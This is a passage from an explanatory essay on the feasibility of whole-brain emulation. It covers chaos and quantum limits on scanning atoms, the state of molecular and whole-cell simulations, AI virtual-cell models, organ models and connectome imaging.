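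A gentler microscope is unlikely to solve this, because picking out an atom with light requires a wavelength about as short as the atom is wide. A photon of that wavelength is an X-ray with more than 3,000 times the energy that holds two carbon atoms together. The physicist Niels Bohr said in 1932 that we "should doubtless kill an animal" by trying to trace the role of single atoms in its vital functions (quoted in Aaronson, 2013, *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*).

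### Storing the result

At 24 bytes per atom, the positions and velocities in a brain come to

1.4 × 10²⁶ atoms × 24 bytes ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁷ bytes

The research firm IDC forecast in 2018 that the world would create or copy about 1.75 × 10²³ bytes in 2025. A record of one brain would take about 19,000 times that much, or 110 trillion hard disks of 30 terabytes each. DNA stores data far more densely, but at two bits per letter the record would still weigh about seven tonnes.

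The format has little precision to spare. Four bytes can distinguish 4.3 billion positions, which across a 15-centimetre brain would be 0.035 nanometres apart, about a third of the width of a hydrogen atom. Nanorobots inside the brain could not hold the data. Each atom's 24 bytes are 192 bits, so even a memory that stored one bit in every atom would need 192 times as many atoms as the brain.

The second law of thermodynamics doesn't rule out measuring every atom in a brain. *Chaos in Humans* (2023), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that it does, because anyone who knew how every molecule in a gas was moving could open and close a tiny door at the right moments, sort the fast molecules from the slow ones, and get useful energy without using any. The standard answer is that the sorter eventually has to erase its notes, which takes energy, so the second law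 still holds. At Landauer's limit, the theoretical minimum, erasing the record of a whole brain would take about 80 million joules, or the energy in a little over two litres of petrol.

### How small errors grow

Suppose somebody had the list anyway. It would contain small errors, and in a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially:

error(t) = error(0) × exp(λt)

The constant λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, sets how fast they grow. If a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size Δ, it lasts for

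t = (1/λ) × ln(Δ / error(0))

Better measurement extends the forecast only slightly, because the forecast's length depends on the logarithm of the starting error. Reducing that error by a factor of a million adds ln(10⁶)/λ, or 13.8/λ, to the forecast, however good it was before. This is about the time the error takes to double twenty times. AI Impacts reports that errors double every 5 to 10 milliseconds in one group of connected guinea pig neurons, so a million-fold improvement would add 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. In recordings of the whole brain's electrical activity during an epileptic seizure, errors double every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, so the same improvement would add 6 to 10 seconds.

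Atoms are much harder to predict. In a simulated liquid, errors in their positions grow by a factor of roughly 2.7 every picosecond. At that rate, an error as small as the Planck length, 10⁻³⁵ metres, would grow to the width of an atom in under 60 picoseconds. Quantum mechanics doesn't allow anything close to that precision. Locating a water molecule to within a hundredth of a nanometre leaves its speed in any given direction uncertain by at least 175 metres per second, nearly half its typical value at body temperature. So no measurement would let us predict where a brain's atoms will be even a nanosecond later.

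Chemists accept this because they rarely care where a particular molecule goes. They want to know how a protein usually folds or how tightly a drug usually binds, and a simulation can get these averages right even if every individual path is wrong.

### Noise and chaos in living brains

A system can be predictable even when its atoms are not. The molecules in a bottle of gas move chaotically, yet the pressure stays steady. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that in some things we care about, including the human brain, small-scale chaos does make the whole unpredictable. They point to weather forecasts, which after about ten days do worse than a guess based on past averages. More intelligence can't recover information that chaos has destroyed, so there would be a limit to what even a machine with unlimited computing power could predict.

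For the brain, the argument requires small molecular differences to be amplified at every level up to behaviour. It fails if activity at some level doesn't depend on the details below it. AI Impacts reviewed the evidence level by level and found both chaotic and orderly behaviour almost everywhere it looked. It thinks an unbroken chain of amplification is likely for at least some important parts of the brain in some circumstances. It also concludes that completely predicting a human brain is "not possible", which is a firmer conclusion than that evidence supports.

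It is well established that chance affects whether a spike releases any chemicals at a synapse, because the release depends on too few molecules for their random motion to average out. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) reports that, for one well-studied type of connection, a spike causes a release about half the time in slices of brain tissue and perhaps a tenth of the time in a living animal. Random molecular motion therefore adds and removes spikes all the time.

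An extra spike can then cause others. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (2010), London, Roth and colleagues recorded from neurons in the part of a living rat's cortex that handles its whiskers. They estimated that one added spike in a neuron produces about 28 more in the neurons it connects to. The estimate comes from recordings of single cells because nobody could record all the connected neurons at once. They concluded that the exact timing of spikes is mostly noise and that the cortex probably carries information in how often neurons fire.

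Monteforte and Wolf (2012) disputed part of this. In their simplified model of a cortical circuit, an added spike barely changed the overall firing rate, but the exact pattern of spikes soon became unrelated to the pattern without it. Nolte and colleagues found a similar divergence in a much more detailed model of 31,346 rat neurons. They saved the model's state and ran it forward twice with different random noise. Within 20 milliseconds, the voltages in the two runs had drifted more than half as far apart as those in unrelated runs. With the noise switched off, adding one spike to one run still made them diverge, but more slowly.

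Those runs had no sensory input. When Nolte and colleagues added some, the model's neurons spiked with timing that was reliable to the millisecond, despite the noise. Neurons in living animals can also respond reliably. *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* (Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues, 2015) reports that when mice touched objects with their whiskers, the responses of neurons in this layer often varied as little as is theoretically possible. The neuroscientist Kanaka Rajan says in The Transmitter's *Is the brain uncontrollable like the weather* that neural circuits can reduce their own chaos when an animal attends to its surroundings.

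Chaos may also be intermittent. In *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits*, Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf (2024) simulated networks in which neurons start their spikes very abruptly, as real cortical neurons seem to. Long stretches of nearly stable activity alternated with short bursts of strong chaos.

The last part of the chain, from spikes to behaviour, has the least evidence. Researchers disagree about whether recordings of the whole brain's normal activity show chaos, though recordings of seizures clearly do. Chance events in a few neurons seem likely to tip some finely balanced decisions, but very unlikely to often determine whether someone can read a sentence or recognise a friend.

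### Copying a person without predicting them

Defenders of brain emulation distinguish between predicting exactly what a person will do and reproducing how likely they are to do different things. Similarly, a climate model can't forecast whether it will rain in Paris on a given day in 2050, but it can estimate how wet Parisian winters will be. Sandberg and Bostrom's looser definition relies on this distinction, since it only requires an emulation to do something the original person might have done, with about the right probability.

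The defence is convincing for short-lived brain activity. If some of your neurons had fired a few milliseconds later this morning, you would still be the same person. An emulation can use a random number generator in place of the brain's molecular noise, and nobody has shown that the real noise does anything that artificial noise couldn't.

Memory is harder, because a brain simulation would need accurate figures for whatever stores a person's memories and character, just as a climate model needs them for whatever determines the climate, such as the shape of the continents and the composition of the air. Memories and character are probably stored in large part in the pattern and strength of the synapses. Large errors there would amount to a brain injury or produce a different person. The climate comparison therefore doesn't remove the need for very detailed scans of the synapses.

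Heninger and Johnson point out that some chaotic systems switch unpredictably between different kinds of behaviour, so that even their averages are impossible to forecast. They argue that if single neurons are like this, no simple model of a neuron will be good enough, and modellers might have to simulate proteins or even atoms, which would make emulation "wildly more difficult". But the companion page from AI Impacts contains some evidence against this. It describes a three-variable neuron model by Hindmarsh and Rose that reproduces chaos, bursts of firing and switching between patterns. A cell can evidently behave chaotically and still have a simple description, though such models may not be accurate enough for an emulation.

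People also learn, so chance events can change them permanently. An emulation and its original would begin to differ within a second, and after ten years they might have different jobs and friends.

At best, then, an emulation could give odds for what the original will do. A woman's emulation, run a thousand times, might accept a certain job in 700 of the runs. She will make the decision only once, so her choice couldn't show whether the 70% figure was right. Researchers could only check many such forecasts together, as weather forecasters do, by seeing whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. These odds would be very useful for many purposes, but people already make good forecasts of this kind about friends and colleagues without simulating anything.

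The defence also removes most of the reason to measure atoms. If any typical arrangement of water molecules will do, a program can fill them in at random, as chemists already do around a protein. The result would still simulate individual atoms, but they would not correspond to the actual atoms in anyone's brain.

### The no-cloning theorem

Quantum mechanics might set a limit even for someone with perfect instruments. The no-cloning theorem shows that no physical process can take a system in an unknown quantum state and produce two systems in that same state. The proof is short. The simplest quantum system, a qubit, has a state a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, where a and b are numbers. Suppose a machine correctly copies |0⟩ to |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ to |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum processes are linear, so given the mixed state, the machine must produce

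a|0⟩|0⟩ + b|1⟩|1⟩

But two real copies would be

(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩)(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩) = a²|0⟩|0⟩ + ab|0⟩|1⟩ + ab|1⟩|0⟩ + b²|1⟩|1⟩

These agree only if a or b is zero. Measuring the qubit first doesn't help, because a measurement yields a single bit and destroys the rest of the information.

The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from copying ordinary facts, such as which neurons connect or how much of a protein a synapse contains. It matters only if something essential about a person depends on fragile quantum states. Aaronson, a computer scientist, regards this as an open scientific question. He thinks only an obstacle in the laws of physics could rule out copying a brain, because an enthusiast can always answer a practical obstacle by imagining a future technology that overcomes it.

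His essay describes one way this could happen. Some qubits might have survived from the early universe without anything large ever recording their state, so nobody could assign even probabilities to their states. Aaronson calls these qubits "freebits". One could arrive in a photon, disturb a few molecules beside an ion channel in a neuron, and make the channel open. Chaos could then amplify the effect until it changed a decision. In that case the climate comparison would fail too, because there would be no correct probabilities for an emulation to match.

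Aaronson is sceptical of this picture and says that evidence could refute it. The best-known candidates for carrying freebits are photons left over from the early universe. These can't reach someone in a deep mine, and it would be odd if people became predictable when they went underground. Nobody knows how long such a small disturbance would take to affect behaviour. Even if freebits exist, an emulation without them might still think, remember and talk like the original, though it wouldn't be a statistically perfect copy.

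### Penrose and Hameroff's theory

The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff make a stronger claim, that no computer can reproduce human thought. Penrose starts from Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. He argues that mathematicians can see that such statements are true, so their brains must use some process that no computer can carry out. Most logicians reject this argument, because mathematicians make mistakes and can't be sure their own reasoning is consistent.

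Penrose and Hameroff place the process in microtubules, the protein tubes that help cells keep their shape. They propose that the proteins in these tubes enter superpositions, quantum combinations of two arrangements at once, until gravity makes them collapse after a time of about ħ/E. ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and E is a gravitational energy that grows with the difference between the two arrangements. Each collapse would contribute a moment of consciousness. The early version of their proposal needed superpositions lasting about 25 milliseconds.

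In 2000, the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that nearby ions and water molecules would destroy such a superposition in microtubules in about 10⁻¹³ seconds, which is 250 billion times too short. This process is called decoherence. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski replied in 2002 that he had assumed much larger differences between the two arrangements than the theory does. They estimated that the superposition would last 10 to 100 microseconds, still at least 250 times too short, and suggested that ordered water around the tubes might extend it.

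AI Impacts notes that the magnetic sense of some birds seems to need quantum states that last at least 100 microseconds, which is surprisingly long in a living thing. These states are the spins of electrons, which interact with their surroundings much more weakly than a moving protein does. AI Impacts knows of no evidence for anything similar in the human brain.

In the experiment that supporters now cite most, Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic. Michael Wiest, who took part in that work, argued in 2025 that this and other results support a quantum theory of consciousness. The delay does suggest that microtubules have some role in anaesthesia. However, neurons also use microtubules to transport materials, so ordinary chemistry could explain the delay, and the experiment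 didn't measure a quantum state. There is currently little reason to think Penrose is right, but if he were, atomic simulation and whole-brain emulation would both fail from the start, because the brain would not obey laws that a computer can calculate.

### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

Jobst Landgrebe, an entrepreneur trained in medicine and mathematics, and the philosopher Barry Smith reach a similar conclusion without relying on new physics. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that no mathematical model can reproduce the behaviour of a complex living system well enough to emulate it, and that machines therefore can't match human intelligence.

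Landgrebe and Smith argue that neither of the main ways to build a model works for living systems, because of several properties these systems have. A living system constantly takes in energy and never settles into equilibrium. Its parts change, and so do the ways they affect each other, as when a neuron starts to make a new kind of receptor. Its behaviour depends on context and history. It is also non-ergodic, which means watching it for a long time doesn't reveal everything it might do. In their view, nobody can write down and solve equations for a system whose variables keep changing, and a model trained on past data will fail because the past isn't a fair sample of the future.

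The part about equations is weak because a system can be simulated without a general formula. Astronomers have no practical general formula for three bodies that attract each other by gravity, yet they guide spacecraft by calculating the motion in small steps. Molecular dynamics does the same for atoms. It can also handle changing variables, because a new receptor is only a new arrangement of atoms, and the forces between atoms stay the same. The argument is therefore weakest against atomic simulation, which fails for other reasons. It applies most strongly to models that leave out the atoms, because their builders have to guess which larger parts and interactions will matter.

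Landgrebe and Smith are right that we can't predict a living system exactly over the long term, but an emulation doesn't require such prediction. A machine also doesn't need a model of the brain to do what brains do. In their book, they denied on the same grounds that machines could master human conversation, and language models have since done much of what they ruled out.

Their point about training data is more durable, because it applies to any cell or brain model trained on recordings. Modellers can test how often such a model goes wrong for a disease or drug that its data didn't include, starting with models of single cells.

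## What computer models of cells have achieved

Simulations that track every atom can so far handle single proteins, viruses and small volumes of the fluid inside cells. Models of entire cells also exist, and the best of them reproduces a bacterium's life quite closely, but it does not simulate individual atoms.

### The largest and longest atomic simulations

One of the largest atomic simulations is of an exhaled droplet containing a coronavirus. Wauer, Calvó-Tusell and colleagues (2026), in *Condensate-Like Organization in Respiratory Aerosols Modulates the Dynamics of an Airborne Virus*, describe a particle 270 nanometres across that contains about a billion atoms. They simulated it for 505.8 nanoseconds. An earlier version, described in *#COVIDisAirborne*, ran in 2021 on Summit, an American supercomputer. In the newer simulation, fats initially scattered through the droplet gathered into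 clusters, and the virus's spike proteins attracted about 30% more of these fats when open than when closed. Real droplets can float for minutes or hours, and one minute is about 120 million times as long as the simulated period.

These models have grown quickly. In 2017, Perilla and Schulten published a simulation of the protein shell of HIV. They used the Titan supercomputer to model 64 million atoms over 1.2 microseconds of simulated time. *AI-Driven Multiscale Simulations Illuminate Mechanisms of SARS-CoV-2 Spike Dynamics* describes a model of the coronavirus's outer envelope that had reached 305 million atoms by 2020, on the Summit supercomputer.

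Simulations of smaller systems can cover much longer periods. In 2010, the company D. E. Shaw Research simulated a full millisecond for one small protein and the water around it, about 18,000 atoms. It used Anton, a computer it had designed solely for molecular dynamics. *Recent advances in modeling and simulation of biological phenomena* (Mathur, Miranda and Nunes-Alves, 2026) reviews work on cytoplasm, the crowded fluid inside cells. The longest atom-by-atom simulation it lists, run on Anton 2, covers 35 microseconds in a patch of human cytoplasm with 10 to 14 large molecules. In a similar simulation, three enzymes that break down sugar briefly joined together, but which ones touched depended on the force field used.

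Multiplying the number of atoms by the seconds simulated roughly measures how much each simulation covers. The droplet simulation covers about 500 atom-seconds and the millisecond protein run covers 18. Simulating a human cell for one day would cover 8.6 × 10¹⁸ atom-seconds.

Force fields that come close to quantum accuracy can handle far fewer atoms. *UBio-MolFM* (2026) describes a machine-learned force field that can simulate up to 120,000 atoms of water on a single Nvidia chip. Its developers tested it on a potassium channel, a type of protein that neurons need to produce spikes.

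Coarse-graining has made it almost possible to simulate an entire cell. Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell*, built a model of JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium with an artificially reduced genome. The model has 561 million beads, which represent more than six billion atoms, nearly half of them in the water outside the cell. Despite the paper's title, they could not run the model, because it had too many particles for the standard software. BioExcel, a European centre that develops such software, has since raised the software's limit from about 179 million particles to 1.4 billion and run a scaled-down version of the cell for 100 nanoseconds. The real bacterium takes 105 minutes to grow and divide, which is 63 billion times as long as that simulation.

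### Why steel is easier than a cell

Simulations of metals have included far more atoms. In *Unfolding an Atomistic World*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated the steel of a nuclear reactor's pressure vessel in separate blocks of up to 16 trillion atoms. On ORISE, a Chinese supercomputer, they ran 708,600 blocks of two trillion atoms each. The total of 1.4 × 10¹⁸ atoms is about 14,000 times the number in a typical human cell, but that much steel would weigh only about a tenth of a milligram.

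Steel is easier because its atoms form a crystal and nearly all of them stay where they are. Radiation knocks some out of place and leaves gaps. Over the years, neighbouring atoms hop into these gaps, impurities such as copper collect in clumps, and the steel becomes brittle. A program can therefore ignore the constant vibration of the atoms and simulate only the hops. The rate of a given hop is

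r = r₀ exp(−E/kT)

where E is the energy an atom needs to get past its neighbours, k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature, and r₀ is roughly how often the atom tries. The program picks a hop at random, giving faster ones a better chance, and then moves the clock forward by the expected waiting time. This method is called kinetic Monte Carlo. It doesn't need exact positions or velocities, because a label for the element at each site is enough.

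Han and colleagues trained a neural network to favour hops that change the steel over those that only move an atom back and forth. This made their simulation 160 to 450 times faster than the ordinary method. They also ran every block independently. Damage in one spot affects only surroundings less than about 100 nanometres away, while a block is more than 2,000 nanometres wide, so a large sample of blocks can represent the whole vessel.

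None of this works for the atoms in a cell. Atoms in water and proteins have no fixed sites, so nobody can list their possible moves in advance. A cell also can't be divided into independent blocks, because its parts constantly exchange molecules and a bacterium's chromosome is one long molecule that runs through the whole cell. A similar method does work if whole molecules hop instead of atoms, and if someone has already measured how fast those molecules react.

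### A bacterium simulated from birth to division

*Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026) simulated the complete life cycle of the bacterium JCVI-syn3A in this way. The simulation took six days on two graphics chips. The J. Craig Venter Institute made this bacterium by removing most of the genes that a natural one can do without in the laboratory. It has 493 genes on one circular chromosome of 543,000 base pairs (the "letters" of DNA).

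The model combines four methods, because some molecules in a cell are extremely common and others are rare. Small molecules such as sugars are so numerous that only their concentrations matter, and ordinary differential equations describe how these rise and fall. A gene, by contrast, may have only one or two working copies in the form of messenger RNA at any time, so chance has a large effect. For rare molecules, the program calculates how likely each reaction is in the next short interval Δt. If a volume V holds n_A molecules of one kind and n_B of another, and they react with rate constant k, the probability is approximately

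P = k × n_A × n_B × Δt / V

The program then draws random numbers to decide which reactions happen.

A third method tracks the positions of proteins and RNA molecules by dividing the cell into cubes 10 nanometres wide, as ScienceBlog's *Scientists Simulate an Entire Living Cell Growing and Dividing in 4D* explains. The molecules hop at random between neighbouring cubes and can react only if they meet. The chromosome is far too long to fit in a cube, so the fourth method treats it as a chain of about 54,000 beads pushed around by random forces. Each bead represents ten base pairs. The four methods regularly exchange results, so if the cell runs short of the building blocks of DNA, for instance, it copies its chromosome more slowly.

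*Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes* (Maytin, Gilbert and Luthey-Schulten, 2026) gives the timing of a typical run. The cell starts copying its DNA after 5 minutes and finishes by minute 50. Its volume has doubled by minute 65 and its surface area by minute 105, when it splits in two. The University of Illinois reports that the average length of the simulated cycle was within two minutes of the real cell's. The team simulated 50 cells, each slightly different because of chance. This took 15,000 hours of graphics-chip time, according to the Center for Quantitative Cell Biology's *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026).

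The model is far from an atom-by-atom simulation. A typical protein in it has a location and a list of possible reactions, but no shape. The modellers have to supply the reaction rates because the model can't calculate them from a protein's structure.

### Which rates were measured

The 2026 model builds on one from 2022. *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell*, by Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues, gives the sources for the numbers in the 2022 model. The last two rows of the table describe additions in the 2026 model.

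| Input | Where it came from |
| --- | --- |
| Numbers of most proteins | Measured in JCVI-syn3A |
| Binding of the protein that starts DNA copying | Measured on single molecules |
| Most other reaction rates | Measured in related organisms |
| Starting concentrations of small molecules | Scaled mainly from *E. coli*, a much larger bacterium |
| How often the cell reads each gene | Set partly from the measured protein numbers |
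| Numbers of a few key enzymes | Measured, then raised to resemble other bacteria |
| Energy to import a nutrient molecule | Assumed to be one ATP |
| Speed of DNA copying | Based on measurements in related bacteria |
| Force that separates the two chromosomes | Invented |

Some of the adjustments were large. The team had measured 227 copies of one enzyme that breaks down sugar, but used 775 because the lower figure didn't fit the known chemistry. The model produces about the right amount of each protein, but this is less impressive because measured protein numbers helped set how often the simulated cell reads each gene.

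The division time is a better test because it depends on many reactions. The 2022 model, which ignored positions when simulating full cycles, already came close, with an average of 97 minutes. But the team used experiments both to refine the newer model and to check it, so the two-minute agreement was not a blind prediction. It shows that many measurements from different sources can fit together into a working simulated cell, but not how well the model would predict a cell that nobody has studied.

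Sometimes the measurements change as well. Bacteria copy their DNA from a starting point, the origin, to an end point, the terminus, so a growing population has more origins than termini. In 2022 the team measured more than three origins per terminus, but their model could produce at most two. In 2026 they used DNA sequencing instead and found about 1.2 origins per terminus, close to the new model's 1.28.

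The invented force is the clearest gap in the model. Nobody fully understands how this bacterium separates its two chromosomes, so the program pushes them apart with about 12 piconewtons. Maytin and colleagues later tried to do without it. In many bacteria, ring-shaped proteins called SMC complexes pull DNA into loops, which helps to separate the copies. The team varied the number of complexes N, their speed v and the time τ that each stays attached, and found that the result depended mostly on a single quantity:

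loop coverage = Nvτ / L

where L is the length of the chromosome. When this was greater than 1, meaning that the loops could in principle cover the whole chromosome, the copies nearly always separated without help.

However, the simulated DNA also clumped together more than real DNA does, so the team had to temporarily make it three times as thick. Maytin and colleagues acknowledge that this may make up for something the model lacks, such as the electrical repulsion between strands.

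In 2022, 87 of the bacterium's 452 protein-coding genes had no clear function. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* had earlier identified 30 genes of unknown function that the cell can't live without. A model can include how the cell makes these genes' proteins, but not what the proteins do.

Even so, a model like this can give biologists ideas for experiments. In the 2022 version, 33 of 207 simulated cells ran out of a molecule they needed to take in sugar. The problem went away in simulations that restored one of the genes the bacterium's makers had removed, and biologists can test whether that gene also helps real cells.

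### How far whole-cell models have come

The first whole-cell model appeared in 2012, when Karr and colleagues at Stanford University simulated *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with 525 genes that divides about every nine hours. They split the cell's activity into 28 processes, such as copying DNA and making proteins. The program ran each process separately for one second of simulated time, combined the results, and then did the same for the next second.

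Unlike the 2026 model, Karr and colleagues' model had no map of where molecules were. It assumed that the cell uses its nutrients in the way that lets it grow fastest, instead of calculating the speed of each metabolic reaction. Karr and colleagues also switched off genes one at a time to see whether the simulated cell survived, and the result matched experiments in 79% of cases. Some of the mismatches pointed to enzyme rates that were probably wrong, and later measurements supported the corrected values. *Designing minimal genomes using whole-cell models* (Rees-Garbutt, Chalkley and colleagues, 2020) used such models to look for even smaller genomes.

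Over fourteen years, these models have added the positions of molecules and more realistic chemistry, but the organisms they simulate are still about the same size. A 2020 model of *E. coli* covered only 43% of the genes whose function was well understood. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and a typical human cell contains roughly 30,000 times as much matter as JCVI-syn3A.

The main obstacle to simulating a human cell is probably missing data rather than computing power. Nobody has measured most of the rates such a model would need, and many differ between a liver cell and a neuron. If the work grew in proportion to the amount of matter, 10,000 graphics chips could simulate 105 minutes of a human cell in about 40 days, which is expensive but possible.

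### Predicting without simulating

AlphaFold suggests that simulating a process may be unnecessary when only the end result is needed. It predicts a protein's shape without simulating how the protein folds, so it needs no rates, and for many proteins its prediction is about as accurate as a laboratory measurement.

This worked because the data were unusually good. Since 1971, researchers have deposited measured protein structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which supplied AlphaFold's training examples. AlphaFold also used the sequences of related proteins from many species. When two parts of a protein touch, a mutation in one often goes with a matching mutation in the other, so the sequences contain clues to the shape. Since 1994, a regular competition has asked entrants to predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published, which makes it hard for researchers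 to overestimate their progress.

The same data show much less about how proteins move. Poma, Cofas-Vargas and colleagues note in *Computational methods in physical virology* (2026) that standard methods for measuring structures miss the brief intermediate shapes that proteins need for their work. Groups of proteins have also been harder to model. Stevens and colleagues used AlphaFold's shapes for individual proteins when they built their bacterium, but they still needed measured structures for the larger assemblies that carry nutrients through the membrane.

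Much more data is missing for whole cells. Databases of reaction rates combine results from different species and laboratory conditions, and they lack values for many enzymes. No archive records what thousands of kinds of molecules do in one living cell from minute to minute, because no instrument can measure that.

### AI virtual cells

Many groups now train neural networks, usually called virtual cells, on existing cell data. Most of these networks predict how strongly a cell will use each of its genes after a change such as a new drug or the loss of a gene. Unlike the model of JCVI-syn3A, they have no list of reactions and usually no map of the cell.

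The training data come mainly from single-cell sequencing, which counts the messenger RNA from each gene in individual cells. In the most useful experiments, researchers switch off a different gene in each group of cells, or add different drugs, and compare the counts with those from untreated cells. One such collection, Tahoe-100M, covers about 100 million cancer cells and 1,100 drug treatments. But sequencing destroys the cell, so researchers can't measure the same cell before and after treatment. The model is instead trained on differences between treated and untreated groups. The data also cover only RNA, which is an imperfect guide to the proteins that carry out most of the cell's functions.

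The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, launched the Virtual Cell Challenge in 2025 to compare such models. It switched off 300 genes, one at a time, in human stem cells. Entrants received the results for 150 of them and had to predict the rest, with 100 kept back for the final test. Arc used three scores:

- The first checked whether a model identified the right genes as having changed.
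- The second checked whether its prediction for one switched-off gene resembled the true result for that gene more than the results for the others.
- The third was the average error over all genes.

The second score is needed because a model can have a small average error without learning much. The activity of most genes hardly changes in most experiments, and many different disturbances produce a similar stress response. A program that always predicts the average response will therefore be nearly right about most genes, but it can't help anyone choose between two drugs because it predicts the same response to both.

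### Tests against simple methods

In 2024, Bendidi and colleagues tested several large models that had learned from millions of cells. They measured how well each model's summary of a cell captured the effects of switching off genes. Principal component analysis, a statistical method from 1901 that summarises data by the few directions in which they vary most, did better than the large models, and so did a fairly small neural network.

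Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders published a more direct test of prediction in *Nature Methods* in 2025. They used data in which researchers had made cells overuse 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. Seven deep-learning models trained on the single genes and half of the pairs, and then predicted the other half. The simple rival just added the two separate effects:

predicted result for A and B = y₀ + (y_A − y₀) + (y_B − y₀)

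Here y₀ is a gene's activity in an untreated cell, and y_A and y_B are its activity when gene A or gene B alone is overactive. All seven models had larger errors than this sum. By design, the sum can't predict cases where two genes together have a different effect from their separate effects added up, which is where a good model would be most valuable. The deep-learning models weren't good at finding those cases either.

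The same study also tested the models on genes whose alteration was not in their training data. None of the models consistently beat a simple linear formula or even the average of the training results. The linear formula improved with data from earlier experiments that altered genes, but hardly at all with a large atlas of undisturbed cells, so the kind of data evidently mattered more than the amount.

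Some researchers think these comparisons are too harsh. Miller and colleagues argued later in 2025 that common error measures favour predictions near the average, and that deep-learning models beat uninformative baselines when the measures are better calibrated. Arc reported the same year that its model, State, consistently outperformed simple methods on the very large Tahoe collection. Both sides could be right, since the models may have learned something real that helps when there is enough similar data but adds little in smaller experiments or on unfamiliar genes.

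The first Virtual Cell Challenge, whose results Arc announced in December 2025, didn't settle this. More than a thousand teams took part, and the successful entries tended to combine neural networks with older statistical methods. Some entrants found that rescaling their predictions raised their scores without making the predictions more accurate. Arc added a prize for models that did well on a wider range of measures. Protein folding predictions were easier to judge, because everyone could agree on what made a predicted structure close to the real one.

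Newer models are meant to cover more kinds of cells and data. Arc's Stack, from January 2026, takes example cells as input with each question, so it can make predictions about an unfamiliar cell type without further training. Biohub, the research institute funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, is building an open collection of models for cells from different tissues and people. GenBio AI wants to connect separate models of DNA, proteins, cells and tissues. Its co-founder Eric Xing told Axios in 2026 that it would soon release "the world's first implementation of the virtual cell", but the announcement came without test results. For now, the aim is to discard weak drug ideas early. Axios notes that these systems can treat correlations as causes.

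### Organs and whole bodies

Models of organs leave out nearly all the molecules but are much more established in medicine. Heart models have the longest history, beginning in 1960, when Denis Noble published equations for the electrical activity of a heart cell. Current versions describe a human heart cell with a few dozen variables, mostly voltages, ion concentrations and the states of ion channels. Researchers connect many of these model cells in the shape of a heart to simulate how a beat spreads through it. In 2019, Boyle and colleagues built models from scans of ten patients with an irregular heartbeat and used them to choose the tissue for surgeons to destroy.

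Drug companies use the single-cell version to check for dangerous side effects. They measure how strongly a drug blocks several ion channels, enter the results into the model, and see whether the simulated heartbeat becomes unstable. International guidance that drug regulators adopted in 2022 allows these simulations as evidence about a drug's safety, alongside laboratory and clinical data.

In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a diabetes simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for animal tests of programs that control insulin pumps. The simulator contains 300 virtual patients, including children, and uses about a dozen equations to describe how glucose and insulin move through each patient's body. Researchers can see whether a control program would let someone's blood sugar fall dangerously low before they try it on a person.

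Another common type of model covers the whole body but follows only one drug at a time. It treats each organ as a container connected to the others by the blood. For an organ of volume V with blood flow Q, the drug's concentration C changes as

V × dC/dt = Q × (C_blood − C/K)

where C_blood is the concentration in the arriving blood and K measures how strongly the organ's tissue holds on to the drug. The liver and kidneys need further terms because they remove it. The FDA accepts these models for questions such as how one medicine will affect the level of another, sometimes in place of a clinical trial.

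The broadest models try to include all the body's main systems. HumMod, from the University of Mississippi, has about 5,000 variables for the heart, lungs, kidneys, hormones, nerves and metabolism. It can simulate how blood pressure responds to bleeding, for example, but it represents a typical person and does not model individual cells. Axios reported in 2026 that researchers were not close to building a virtual human.

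Regulators judge whether a model is reliable enough for a particular decision, which the FDA calls its "context of use", rather than whether it is a faithful copy of a body. The diabetes simulator can help show that an insulin pump is ready for human trials, but that acceptance doesn't extend to a new heart drug, or even to a new kind of insulin that the body absorbs differently.

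## What brain mapping and recording can supply

A brain emulation has to reproduce the synapses of one particular brain. It therefore needs more cellular detail than a model of a heart, which can skip most of that detail because neighbouring heart cells behave much alike. The emulation needs a map of the wiring, which researchers make from brain tissue after death, and recordings of activity, which they can make only while the brain is alive. Researchers have made much more progress on mapping than on recording.

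### Making a connectome

The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide, and the gap between two neurons at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. An ordinary light microscope blurs anything smaller than about 250 nanometres, so nearly all connectomes are made with electron microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the usual steps.

Researchers pump chemicals through the brain as the animal dies, which fixes the tissue in place. They remove the brain and stain it with heavy metals such as osmium, which make the cell membranes visible under an electron microscope. Then they cut it into slices 30 to 100 nanometres thick and photograph every slice. Some microscopes instead photograph the surface of a block of tissue, shave off a layer as thin as five nanometres, and photograph the new surface.

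The fastest machines scan with 91 beams at once. Each records 100 to 200 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) per second, allowing for maintenance and changes of sample. At the higher rate, twenty of them would need about four years to image a mouse brain in voxels 10 nanometres wide.

Software then aligns the images and traces each neuron through them. One common program, a flood-filling network, starts at a point inside a cell and spreads outwards to every voxel it judges to be part of the same cell. It has to be extremely accurate. An axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 images spaced 20 nanometres apart, so if the software makes a mistake in one image out of 10,000, the chance of tracing the whole axon correctly is

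(1 − 0.0001)^50,000 ≈ 0.7%

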